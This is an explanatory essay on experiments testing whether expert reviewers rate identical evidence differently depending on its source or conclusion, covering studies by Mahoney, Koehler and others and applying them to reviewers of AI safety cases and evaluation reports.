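# Whether expert reviewers judge identical evidence differently by source or conclusion

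## Evidence, source and conclusion in expert review

In expert review, people with special knowledge judge a piece of work before others act on it. Journal editors use it to choose papers, and regulators use it when they license drugs or reactors. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested experimentally whether experts judge the same evidence differently when only its source or conclusion changes. Most of these experiments studied scientists, doctors, auditors and forensic examiners. The same question now arises for people who check AI developers' safety evidence.

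In an invented example, a company wants to know whether its new AI model could help someone break into a computer network. Testers give the model 40 hacking tasks, and it completes six. Ruth, a security expert, receives a report on these tests that ends with the verdict "safe to release". Martin, who has the same training, receives the same report, except that its verdict is "not safe to release". Ruth rates the quality of the testing eight out of ten, and Martin rates it five.

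In a different set-up, both copies end with "safe to release", but Ruth's cover names the developer and Martin's names an organisation known for attacking that developer. Their marks differ again.

One pair of marks proves nothing, since Martin may be the harsher marker. An experiment would need many reviewers, randomly assigned to read one copy or the other. If the gap remained, whether anyone had made a mistake would depend on what exactly Ruth and Martin were judging.

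### Methods, support and probability

"How good is this report?" runs together at least three questions.

One is whether the methods are sound: whether the tests measure the ability they are supposed to measure, and whether the testers scored them properly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this kind of check a methodology review. Its examples include "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player hunts for hidden pieces of text in deliberately weak computer systems. A reviewer has to ask whether these exercises test real offensive skill or only a knack for puzzles. Ruth and Martin could answer that with the last page of the report torn off, so the verdict printed there gives them no reason to differ. (A table of results can sometimes expose a bad test, for instance when every model scores zero because the tasks are too hard. But Ruth and Martin have the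 same table.)

How strongly the data support the claim is a separate question. In *Confirmation Bias*, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson (1998) calls an observation diagnostic when it fits a hypothesis better than it fits the rival hypotheses. A score of six tasks out of 40 would be strong evidence that the model is a poor hacker if a good hacker would almost never score so low. But if the testers gave the model ten minutes and no tools, a good hacker might well have scored six too, and the result would be very weak evidence. Support can also be weak when the methods are sound, since a careful test of routine break-ins may not show whether the model can carry out new kinds of attack.

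The verdict on the last page matters for this question because it determines which claim Ruth and Martin each assess. Ruth has to say whether six out of 40 supports "safe", while Martin has to say whether it supports "not safe". The same number can support one claim better than the other, so if their marks for support differ, neither has necessarily made a mistake. A fair comparison would ask both of them about the same claim.

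The reviewer also judges how probable the claim is after reading the report. That judgment depends partly on the reviewer's *prior*, the probability they gave the claim before seeing the new evidence, based on everything they already knew. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reviewer with a high prior may end up very confident in a safety claim even though the evidence contributed hardly anything. It therefore recommends measures that compare the probability before with the probability after. If Ruth was 95% sure that the model was safe before she read the report and 96% sure afterwards, the 40 tasks raised her confidence by only one percentage point. Two reviewers who agree about the methods and the support can still reach very different final probabilities if their priors differ, and a later section shows the calculation.

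People who check safety arguments for a living already sort their doubts along similar lines. They call a specific doubt a *defeater* if it would, when sustained, undermine a claim or a step in the argument. Barrett and colleagues describe three types, and the hacking report could run into any of them:

- An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence. Perhaps the testers scored four of the tasks wrongly.
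- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. Perhaps all 40 tasks are old exercises, so that a low score on them says little about present-day networks.
- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim itself. Perhaps someone has already broken into a bank with the model's help, in which case "safe" is in trouble however well the testers did their work.

The distinction between these questions matters for interpreting the experiments in the following sections, because many rating scales don't separate them. A reviewer asked how "convincing" a report is may be answering any of the questions, or some combination. Such ratings can reasonably differ by source or conclusion, but a difference in ratings of the methods alone is much harder to justify when the methods are word for word the same.

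### Names for the gaps

A *conclusion effect* is a change in a reviewer's rating caused only by the direction of the reported result. For example, reviewers in general might rate the same testing higher when the report's conclusion is "safe".

An *agreement effect* is the part of a conclusion effect that depends on whether the result matches the reviewer's prior view. Suppose reviewers who already thought the model harmless rate the "safe" report higher, and reviewers who already feared the model rate the "not safe" report higher. The two reports' average ratings might be equal even though each group favours the report it agrees with. If all reviewers prefer the "safe" report to the same degree, whatever they believed beforehand, there is a conclusion effect but no agreement effect.

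A special case in research journals is the *positive-result preference*, in which reviewers rate a study higher when it reports an effect than when the same study reports none, whatever they believe. The word "positive" can be misleading when the study is about an AI model, because a positive result on a test for a dangerous ability means that the model has it, which is bad news for the developer.

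A *source effect* is a change in the rating caused only by which author, institution or funder is named on the document. The second version of the example, with the two covers, would show one. An *allegiance effect* is a shift in an expert's judgement towards the side that hired the expert. If Ruth rates the developer's report higher because the developer pays her fee, that is an allegiance effect, not a source effect.

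These terms describe gaps between ratings and don't imply a fault. They don't specify what caused a gap or whether the reviewer had a good reason for it.

### A wish, a belief or a group

Psychologists have three main candidates for what produces such gaps when the reviewer has no good reason.

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning that a wish steers towards a particular conclusion. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning. This includes a wish for money and the hope that a project one once recommended will turn out well. Kunda distinguishes directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion, from accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it may be. Someone can have both at once. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025),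 notes that researchers usually reserve the term for cases where the directional goal is strong and outweighs the wish to be accurate. The term has that meaning here.

On Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They search their memory for facts and rules that would support it, but don't notice that the search is one-sided. They keep what she calls, borrowing a phrase from earlier work, an "illusion of objectivity". Effort may also play a role. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a view on which people accept welcome information with little scrutiny and examine unwelcome information critically.

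An expert is well placed to do both because nearly every set of tests has real weaknesses that a knowledgeable person can find. Suppose Martin wants the model released. He can correctly object that 40 tasks make a small sample and that nobody measured how human hackers would do on them. His mistake, if he made one, is that he would have accepted the same weaknesses in a report that concluded "safe". Nobody could learn this from his written comments without also seeing how a second copy of the report, with the opposite conclusion, was reviewed.

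*Confirmation bias* means seeking, noticing or crediting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. Nickerson contrasts this mostly unwitting bias with the work of a lawyer, who builds a one-sided case on purpose. He holds that it occurs even when people have no stake in the answer. A safety researcher who is convinced that a model is dangerous may hope to be wrong and still read every ambiguous test log as a sign of danger.

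*Identity-protective cognition* is motivated reasoning driven by the wish to keep one's standing in a group that holds a certain view. In *Motivated reasoning & its cognates*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan explains that this motive can be strong because people rely on their families, faculties, churches and parties for material and emotional support, and accepting a claim that contradicts what such a group stands for may damage those ties. He stresses that the process is unconscious, so even a person who sincerely wants to judge fairly can be subject to it.

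Confirmation bias and identity-protective cognition are hard for an observer to tell apart. In a later essay, *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016), Kahan distinguishes them by what determines the weight a person gives to new evidence. Someone who only wants the truth uses a standard independent of both their prior beliefs and their group. In confirmation bias, the weight depends on the person's prior beliefs. In identity-protective cognition, it depends on how believing the evidence would affect the person's place in the group. But prior beliefs often come from the group too, so the person seems to be defending an old belief when the group is the source of both the belief and the weighting. The two explanations can be distinguished on a brand-new question, where a person has no prior belief to confirm but may still belong to a group with leanings.

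Wishes and beliefs in general are also hard to separate, since people tend to believe what they would like to be true. Hutmacher and colleagues report that critics have long argued that a biased rating, by itself, could be explained by either. An experiment can therefore show fairly directly that a paper's conclusion affects its rating, but more evidence is needed to show that a wish caused the effect.

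### Safety cases and evaluation reports

Reviewers of AI models mostly deal with two kinds of document. An *evaluation report* describes the tests run on a model, their results and what its authors infer from them. Ruth and Martin were reading one. A *safety case* is more ambitious. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use.

Safety cases are older than modern AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces them to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to show that their products were safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to think through the safety of the whole system. In a safety case, a company has to argue directly that its product is safe.

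A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues sketch for an AI model. The *objective* defines what counts as safe enough, for instance a chance below one in ten million a year that the model causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. The *argument* breaks this down into smaller claims, such as that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such harm. The *evidence* supports those claims and includes an evaluation report with its methods, results and test script. The *scope* states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and with which safeguards. Critics say safety cases create a false sense of assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work.

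A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the argument has to overcome that assumption. A reviewer who demands more support for "safe" than for "not safe" may therefore be following this convention rather than showing bias. But the convention doesn't justify rating the design of the same test as better or worse depending on the verdict.

The developer normally writes the safety case. Someone inside or outside the company reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker, such as the board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Evaluation reports may come from the developer's own staff or from a *third-party evaluator*, an outside organisation that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence. The Frontier Model Forum names METR and Apollo Research as organisations that bring their own test methods. It also describes a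 "holistic review", in which outside assessors take the developer's tests as given and check whether the conclusions follow.

The reviewer of a safety case almost always knows its source and its conclusion. The document carries the company's name, and its main claim is always some version of "this system is safe enough", since a developer has little reason to submit a case for the opposite. Bias among the developers who write these cases is a familiar worry, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites their confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as a reason for outside review. But outside reviewers also have priors, and they belong to groups with views about AI companies.

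### When others rely on the verdict

Whether reviewers judge evidence consistently matters more when other people rely on their verdict. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need some way to check what AI companies say about their safeguards. Publishing everything would not work, they argue, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and most readers could not interpret them. They propose that independent auditors examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. A board or regulator might see the full report, and the public a summary or redacted version.

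When an auditor lets a study's conclusion influence their judgement of its methods, the error reaches more people than an ordinary reader's would. Insurers and policymakers adopt it, and they cannot correct it because they never see the tests. Leniency towards a finding of "safe" may allow a dangerous model to be released, while reflexive suspicion of any evidence from a developer may hold back a sound model or cause reviewers to dismiss good evidence.

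People who rely on a reviewer's verdict also need to know what the reviewer meant by it. "We did not find the case convincing" might mean that the tests were bad, that the tests were good but proved little, or that the reviewer doubted the company from the start and still does. A verdict based on that earlier doubt can mislead even when the doubt is reasonable. If an insurer already distrusts the company because of its public record, and then trusts it even less because of a verdict based on the same record, the insurer has counted one piece of evidence twice. Insurers could avoid this mistake if reviewers stated separately how much the tests alone should change a reader's view.

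## How experiments hold the evidence fixed

Random assignment addresses the worry that Martin is just a harsh marker. With 200 reviewers, both groups get roughly equal numbers of harsh markers, tired people and people who dislike hacking exercises. If the groups' average marks still differ by more than chance would explain, a difference between the versions caused the gap.

The hard part is making sure that only one thing differs.

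### Changing the result

The simplest way to change a result without changing the methods is to swap labels. For example, a graph might show a rising curve labelled "treated" and a flat one labelled "untreated". Swapping the labels reverses the finding but leaves the sample size and the scatter in the data the same. Mahoney (1977) did this in *Publication Prejudices* with a paper he sent to psychology referees. The researcher randomly assigns reviewers to a version and measures their ratings, preferably with a separate scale for the methods.

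One version of the result can still be more plausible than the other. If the treatment is a well-tested painkiller, the swapped graph shows it making pain worse, and a sensible reader may suspect that someone mixed up the pills. Label swaps therefore work best on open questions, where neither answer would astonish informed people.

Evidence is harder to hold fixed when the experiment changes the subject of the study. Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000), in *A randomized controlled study of reviewer bias against an unconventional therapy*, wrote two versions of a short report on treating obesity, identical except that one concerned an orthodox therapy and the other an unconventional one. Green, in *Biased Reviewers?*, objected that they had ignored whether there was any scientific reason to expect the unconventional therapy to work. This is a fair objection to the design, because what reviewers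 already knew about the two therapies differed.

### Calculating the two effects

Suppose 200 reviewers rate the methods of the hacking report out of ten, and half of them read each version. Before reading, each reviewer said whether they expected the model to be safe, and they split evenly. These are invented averages:

| | "Safe" version | "Not safe" version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected the model to be safe | 7.6 | 5.8 | +1.8 |
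| Expected it to be unsafe | 6.6 | 6.8 | −0.2 |
| All reviewers | 7.1 | 6.3 | +0.8 |

The conclusion effect comes from the bottom row:

Conclusion effect = mean rating of "safe" version − mean rating of "not safe" version = 7.1 − 6.3 = 0.8

The agreement effect compares the two rows above it:

Agreement effect = (difference among reviewers who favour the claim) − (difference among reviewers who oppose it) = 1.8 − (−0.2) = 2.0

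Statisticians call this second quantity an interaction because the effect of the verdict depends on who is reading. In the table, reviewers on average favour the "safe" version by 0.8, and each camp moves a further 1.0 towards its own side, so the difference is 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 for the optimists and 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 for the pessimists. If the differences had been +1.0 and −1.0, the conclusion effect would have been zero, and a researcher who never asked about prior views would have missed the agreement effect.

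Experimenters can't randomise what people believe, only which version they see. The optimists may also be younger or more likely to work for developers, and either trait might explain why they react differently.

Reviewers' beliefs are also difficult to measure. If researchers ask about them beforehand, reviewers may guess the purpose of the study, and if they ask afterwards, reading the report may already have changed the answer. Mahoney inferred his referees' views from the behaviourist journal they reviewed for. This avoided revealing the study's purpose, but all his referees came from one camp, so he had no difference in ratings from an opposing camp to subtract from theirs. Boudreau (2026) points out in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that some of those referees may also have preferred the finding Mahoney assumed they would dislike.

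### Changing the name or the client

Researchers measure a source effect by keeping the text the same and changing the name on it. Huber and colleagues did this in 2022 with a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and an early-career co-author. They invited more than 3,300 potential reviewers and randomly showed them the laureate as corresponding author, the junior author as corresponding author, or no name. They compared the reviewers' recommendations across the three versions. Both people had written the paper, so the researchers didn't need to invent an author.

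Boudreau argues that reviewers read an author's name as a set of signals about training, resources and past work. An experiment that varies the name can show that it mattered, but not which of those signals influenced reviewers. Researchers can test the influence of money more narrowly. In 2019 John and colleagues kept the authors' names fixed and randomised only whether reviewers saw the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures.

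To test for allegiance effects, a researcher gives every forensic expert the same case file but tells a random half that the prosecution has hired them and the rest that the defence has. The experts might then score how dangerous the defendant is. Random assignment is especially important here because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way, so in real cases the two sides' experts could disagree even if being hired changed nobody's mind.

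The experimenter also has to script what each client says. If the prosecutor were chattier than the defence lawyer, the groups would differ in more than which side hired them. And a one-off job can't reproduce the influence of a client who has sent an expert work for ten years.

### Hiding the name

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) note in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that if researchers put false names on real submissions, reviewers may guess the true authors, and the authors would have to agree to the change. Many researchers therefore show the real name to some reviewers and hide it from others. Boudreau describes a 1990 trial at a general medicine journal in which McNutt and colleagues sent each of 127 manuscripts to two reviewers, one of whom, chosen at random, got a copy with the names removed. Editors who didn't know which copy a reviewer had seen then graded the reviews.

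This compares each paper with itself, but some blinded reviewers still work out who wrote it. In McNutt's trial, 27% of the blinded reviewers identified the authors, and in a 1991 experiment at the *American Economic Review*, blinded referees guessed correctly in about 46% of cases. The measured gap is therefore probably smaller than it would be if blinding always worked.

Researchers who ask which authors gain from open review face a subtler problem, because they can randomise which reviewers see the names but not which authors are famous. At a computer science conference in 2017, Tomkins and colleagues had two blinded and two open reviewers read each paper. They used the blinded reviewers' average score to estimate each paper's quality, then checked whether famous authors did better with open reviewers than that estimate predicted.

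Stelmakh and colleagues show how this can make fair reviewers look biased. Suppose two papers both got a blind score of six, one by a famous author and one by an unknown. Blind scores are noisy (at this conference, two blinded reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.37). If famous authors do write better papers on average, the famous author's six is more likely to understate the paper's quality. Fair open reviewers will then tend to rate that paper higher, and the researcher will mistake this for favouritism. In simulations with no bias, the test could find bias in half of the runs or more, although its nominal error rate was 5%. Stelmakh and colleagues conclude only that this test couldn't settle whether the conference's reviewers were biased.

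Resubmission is the crudest and most famous of these designs. Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, using invented author names and affiliations such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Editors or reviewers recognized three as resubmissions, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine.

But Peters and Ceci randomized nothing, and they had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under their original names. The referees were probably different people, and the papers were at least a year and a half older. These journals also rejected about 80% of all submissions. If each paper had faced those odds independently, at least eight of the nine would have been rejected about 44% of the time. Papers that had already been accepted once would probably do better than that, though some may have been lucky the first time.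 Peters and Ceci had planned a second half, in which they would resubmit rejected papers under famous names, but they had to stop after an editor found out.

### What the reviewers' answers measure

Comparing reviewers' ratings of the methods is the most direct test, since every version describes the methods in the same words. But reviewers don't rate the methods separately from the rest of the paper. Among Mahoney's referees who saw a clear result, the methods rating and the final recommendation correlated at 0.94. Many of them may have judged the paper as a whole first and then chosen ratings to match.

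Planting errors in a paper lets researchers compare reviewers' judgments without a rating scale. They put the same flaws in every version and count how many each reviewer reports. If reviewers report more flaws when the conclusion is unwelcome, they have probably read that version more critically. The count includes only the flaws that reviewers write down, though, and someone who finds one fatal flaw may reject the paper without listing the others.

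A reviewer's final recommendation has real consequences, but it also reflects how new, important or believable the work seems. A reviewer may think two versions are equally well done but want to publish only the one that would change how doctors treat patients.

In practice, counting the errors reviewers find can give a different result from recording their recommendations. In 1998 Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers a fictitious migraine trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who replied missed about two-thirds of the major errors, yet only 15 recommended accepting the paper. The same year, Godlee and colleagues put eight errors into a real paper at the *BMJ*. Reviewers mentioned about two on average, whether or not they could see the authors' names. But the odds of recommending rejection were about half as high among reviewers who couldn't see the names, a difference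 on the border of statistical significance that an error count alone would have missed.

### How many reviewers are enough

Suppose, to invent some figures again, that 90% of all reviewers would accept one version of a paper and 75% would accept the other. An experiment only samples some of these people, so the gap it finds will bounce around the true 15 points. With 100 reviewers per version, the typical size of the bounce (the standard error) is

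√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.053, or 5.3 percentage points.

Under the usual 5% rule, a researcher calls a gap significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means a little over 10 points. About 80% of such experiments would find a gap that large. This percentage is the experiment's *power*, its chance of detecting a real difference.

With 15 reviewers per version, the number Mahoney assigned to each of his groups, the standard error grows to almost 14 points, and a gap must reach about 27 points to be significant. The chance of detecting a true 15-point gap falls to roughly 20%. A small experiment that finds no significant gap is therefore weak evidence that none exists. One that does find a significant gap will overstate it, since the observed gap has to be that large when the true one is only 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller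 gap, such as 90% versus 85%, an experiment needs nearly 700 reviewers per version.

Agreement effects are even harder to detect. Each of the two differences in the formula uses only half of the reviewers, and subtracting one from the other combines their errors. If the camps are equal in size and the ratings equally scattered, the standard error is twice that of the conclusion effect, so detecting an agreement effect takes four times as many reviewers as detecting a conclusion effect of the same size.

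### Replies, suspicion and stakes

Resch and colleagues sent their obesity report to 398 reviewers. About 42% responded, and 141 forms were usable. A low response rate reduces statistical power, and the people who answer may not be typical. The comparison between versions can still be valid if the version doesn't influence who answers. But in the Nobel laureate experiment, people accepted the invitation at different rates depending on the name they saw, so the groups who ended up reviewing may have differed in more than the name. A safer procedure is to send everyone the same invitation and randomise only those who accept.

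Reviewers who guess an experiment's purpose may try hard to look fair, so researchers usually show each person only one version. Godlee and colleagues checked whether being watched affected reviewers by leaving one group unaware that there was a study. That group found about as many errors as the others, which is mildly reassuring, though with a few dozen people per group the researchers could have missed a modest difference. Okike and colleagues published a trial with planted errors in 2016. The registry entry in Veeva's *Testing for the presence of authorship bias in peer review* records that the investigators chose not to register the trial in advance, so that reviewers wouldn't learn of it. Without advance registration, though, outsiders are less able to check that the researchers didn't pick the outcome they liked best after seeing the data.

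When Nakamura and colleagues had reviewers reassess 1,200 real grant applications, no money depended on the scores, so the reviewers may have been more careless than usual, or fairer because no friend or rival stood to gain. Experiments inside live review avoid this problem but can harm real authors, and journals and conferences usually forbid sending the same paper to two of them at once, as *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains. Pleskac and colleagues got around this at a conference by giving each of 530 abstracts both blinded and open reviews, so no author was worse off than another, but they needed more than twice the usual number of reviewers.

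### Deceiving reviewers

Many of these studies depend on deception. Ernst, Resch and Uher (1992) wrote that an earlier study of reviewer bias would have been impossible with informed consent, and that they had told all the participants afterwards. They also mentioned that a similar trial of journals' policies had recently been judged unethical.

The harm from deceiving referees is mostly wasted work and lost trust. One of Mahoney's referees calculated an analysis of variance by hand on data Mahoney had made up, and another wrote almost 2,000 words. After he revealed the truth, 57 referees answered his questionnaire. Thirteen of them reacted negatively, mainly to the deception. Most of the rest were surprised and curious, and many approved.

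As a compromise, Baxt and colleagues wrote to all the journal's reviewers two months before sending out the fake migraine paper. They said the journal would soon assess reviewers' performance, without saying how or when, and let anyone opt out. Those who stayed in knew a test was coming but couldn't tell which manuscript it was. They may have read every paper more carefully in the meantime, which would make the experiment a poorer measure of how they normally review.

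## Results that agree with the reviewer's own view

Mahoney's referees, who did not know they were being studied, reviewed a paper about preschool children and wooden puzzles. In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about how prizes affect children who get them for doing an activity. Some argued that the child may come to value the activity less and lose interest once the prizes stop. Behaviourists, who relied heavily on rewards to change behaviour, strongly disputed this. Mahoney used the disagreement to test how they would treat a paper that contradicted them.

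### Five versions of one paper

Mahoney picked 75 people from the 1974 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods. He asked them to referee a short article, supposedly for a forthcoming volume on behaviour modification. Every copy had the same introduction and methods, and an associate editor of the journal had judged both to be of acceptable quality beforehand.

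In the invented study, three groups of children could play with puzzles or look at books for two weeks while observers measured their interest. For the next four weeks, one group won toys for solving more puzzles, a second had the same puzzles and books without prizes, and a third had neither puzzles nor books. After a six-week break, all the children could play again for four weeks without prizes. These last weeks mattered most because the dispute was about what happens after rewards end.

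Mahoney randomly assigned 15 referees to each of five versions. Two showed clear results in the same graph with the labels swapped, so that the rewarded children did either better or worse afterwards than those who had played without prizes. A third version had no results. The last two had ambiguous results and a discussion section that interpreted them either for or against rewards. If a section was missing, Mahoney told the referees that it was still in preparation and that the editor would judge it separately.

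He received 67 reviews. Ratings ran from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 meant reject, 2 major revisions, 4 minor revisions and 6 accept.

| Version | Reviews | Methods | Recommendation | Noticed an accidental error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear results for rewards | 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Clear results against rewards | 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion for rewards | 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
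| Ambiguous results, discussion against rewards | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

In the famous result, shown in the first two rows, referees rated the same methods 1.8 points higher when the results supported rewards, and their recommendations differed by 1.4 points. They also rated the presentation of the data 4.3 in one version and 2.6 in the other, though the tables and graph differed only in which group had which numbers. But they rated the topic about equally relevant in both versions (5.2 and 4.9), so the contrary result didn't lower every rating.

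One referee who saw the supportive results called the paper "a very fine study". Another, who saw the contrary results, wrote that there were "so many problems with this paper".

The error in the last column was a typing mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. The methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table listed 12 children. Three of the 12 referees with supportive results pointed this out, compared with ten of the 14 with contrary results. A difference in taste can't explain this gap, because the contradiction was in both versions. The other nine referees with supportive results either missed it or didn't think it worth mentioning.

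It's less clear whether the supportive result raised ratings or the contrary result lowered them. Referees who saw no results provide a rough baseline. Their methods rating falls between the other two, which leaves the question open, but their recommendations were about as favourable as those of the referees who saw supportive results. This suggests that the difference in recommendations arose mainly because contrary results lowered them. However, some referees who saw no results assumed that the missing pages were good, writing that they would recommend publication if the rest was as good as what they had read.

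### How much Mahoney's numbers can support

With so few referees, the size of the gap is very uncertain. Mahoney's averages and test statistics give a 95% confidence interval for the methods gap from just above zero to about 3.5 points. (The intervals he printed are different, but each is centred on the test statistic instead of the difference in means, apparently by mistake.) In groups of this size, a gap had to reach about 1.75 points to be statistically significant. Mahoney's was 1.8, so it may well be an overestimate.

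An overall test of the five groups' methods ratings was also far from significant (F = 1.35). The comparison between the first two versions is still informative, because Mahoney planned it in advance and including the other three groups can hide a real difference between two. But he made similar comparisons on several scales without adjusting for their number, so a result that only just passes the usual threshold deserves limited confidence.

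Referees also barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about the methods was 0.03, though they had expected it to be 0.69. With individual ratings this noisy, one or two unusually harsh referees could noticeably change a group's average.

The error count was unplanned, and the difference would no longer have been significant if nine referees instead of ten had noticed the mistake in the contrary version. In the two ambiguous versions, referees caught the mistake more often when the discussion favoured rewards (54%) than when it opposed them (29%), the reverse of what one would expect if dislike of a conclusion makes referees hunt for errors. Perhaps the discussion gave them little to dislike, as it had no clear influence on their ratings either. But when the two versions that favour rewards are pooled and compared with the two that oppose them,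 the detection rates are 40% and 50%, a much smaller difference.

Mahoney inferred from the journal that its referees held behaviourist views, but at least one referee didn't fit. This referee, who saw no results, wrote that the paper would deserve publication only if the rewarded children got worse. Mahoney also had no referees from an opposing camp, so strictly speaking he measured the effect of the paper's conclusion and interpreted it as the effect of agreement with the referee's view.

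His interpretation is still plausible. Both clear versions reported an effect of rewards, so a general preference for positive findings wouldn't easily explain why referees favoured one over the other. But testing his interpretation directly requires reviewers who disagree with each other.

### Reviewers with opposing beliefs

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, did this in two different ways.

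*Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes an experiment in which Koehler instilled weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues in 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences. He then showed them studies with good or poor evidence. The students rated studies higher when the findings agreed with their new beliefs, and the difference was larger among those with strong beliefs.

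Koehler's design removes much of the ambiguity in Mahoney's, because the students had no career stake in an invented issue and knew only what Koehler had told them about it. Mahoney's behaviourists knew a large literature on rewards, and their careers depended partly on rewards being effective. An agreement effect among Koehler's students suggests that a belief can influence ratings without years of loyalty to it. The design is less realistic, though, since a graduate student who learned about an issue an hour ago isn't much like a senior referee defending a life's work.

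Koehler's second study was closer to real life because it involved scientists who already disagreed about extrasensory perception (ESP), the supposed ability to receive information without the known senses. The blogger Ersby (2013) describes the study in detail in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*. Koehler took addresses from parapsychological and sceptical organisations and sent a report of an invented "ganzfeld" experiment to each of 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. In a ganzfeld experiment, a "receiver" who is cut off from ordinary sights and sounds tries to identify a picture that a "sender" elsewhere is concentrating on.

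Koehler varied whether the report found evidence for ESP and how good the experiment was. In the better version, for example, the experimenters randomised more carefully and kept the sender and receiver properly apart. Some parapsychologists received a report without results. Recipients answered nine questions on seven-point scales and could add written comments.

Both camps gave higher ratings to the report that agreed with them, so the same finding raised one group's ratings and lowered the other's. Mahoney's design couldn't reveal this pattern. A general preference for positive results can't explain the reversal, nor can a hidden flaw that makes one version look worse to everybody.

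The sceptics seemed to favour results that agreed with their own view more than the parapsychologists did, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference was only marginally significant (p below 0.10), and the 30% response rate left about 39 sceptics, or roughly ten for each of the four versions. Those who replied may also have had stronger opinions than those who didn't.

In both studies, the agreement effect was larger for general judgements of a report than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly. A general question leaves more room for a reviewer's opinion of the conclusion to affect the answer. A low overall rating is also easier to defend than a claim that a plainly described randomisation procedure was missing. Koehler argued that even the general effect could be rational, and a later section examines his reasoning.

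### Politics, astrology and unconventional medicine

Researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere, which matters because the findings so far might depend on unusual disputes. Few scientists have views about ESP as strong as those of people who join a society to promote or debunk it.

In *Publish or Politic* (1975), Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz asked psychologists to judge a short report about the mental health of left-wing student protesters. In one version the protesters were better adjusted than other students, and in the other they were worse adjusted. More liberal psychologists tended to favour the first version. Comparing more and less liberal reviewers controls for the possibility that everyone found one result more surprising. But politics is only a proxy for what reviewers believed about the protesters, and liberal psychologists may also have known more of them.

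Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) gave psychologists abstracts of invented studies, including some about astrology. The psychologists tended to rate the research more favourably when its findings went against astrology than when they supported it. It is harder to call this bias, because a psychologist has good reason to suspect that something went wrong in a study that supports astrology, even if the abstract doesn't show what. Rating the described method itself as worse is less easily justified, but abstracts give so little detail about methods that readers have to guess much of what was done.

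In *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?*, Ernst explains that he, Resch and their colleagues expected journal reviewers in their obesity experiment to be more critical of a paper on an unconventional therapy than of one on a conventional treatment. As they expected, the odds of a favourable rating were about three times as high for the conventional version, although the confidence interval was wide, from barely above one to about eight. They thought the effect was probably too small to keep good papers on unconventional therapies out of mainstream journals.

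This result is weaker evidence of an agreement effect than Koehler's. Resch and colleagues didn't compare believers in the unconventional therapy with doubters, so nobody knows whether believers would have shown the opposite preference. The experiment does show that reviewers can judge identical methods and numbers differently. But because of the problem Green raised, it can't show whether the reviewers were prejudiced against unconventional treatments or making an informed guess that this one doesn't work.

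### Looking harder for faults

Reviewers can rate identical methods differently depending on their own beliefs, possibly because they examine unwelcome evidence more thoroughly.

The idea owes a lot to an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979, which MacCoun describes in some detail. They recruited 24 students who favoured the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, and showed each student two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one that they don't. One study compared murder rates in different states, and the other compared rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty. For half of the students, the experimenters switched which method went with which finding.

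Students preferred whichever study supported their own view, whatever its method. One supporter of the death penalty read a comparison between states that found deterrence, and praised how carefully the researchers had selected the states. Another supporter read a version of the same comparison that found no deterrence, and complained that the selection was flawed.

Edwards and Smith proposed how this might happen in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996). When people read an argument, some of their beliefs about the issue automatically come to mind. If the argument fits those beliefs, they judge it more or less as it stands. If it conflicts with them, they deliberately search their memory for material to use against it. They weigh this material along with any fair considerations, and it makes the argument seem weaker.

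The search takes time, so this theory makes a prediction about reading speed. It also predicts that people will have more thoughts about an unwelcome argument than a welcome one, and that most of the extra thoughts will be objections. Edwards and Smith compared this theory with two rivals. One is that people have stored more facts that favour their own side. The other, which Edwards and Smith attribute to Kunda, is that people search their memory for support for their own position whichever argument they read. Either could explain biased ratings, but Edwards and Smith argue that neither predicts more thoughts about unwelcome arguments than about welcome ones.

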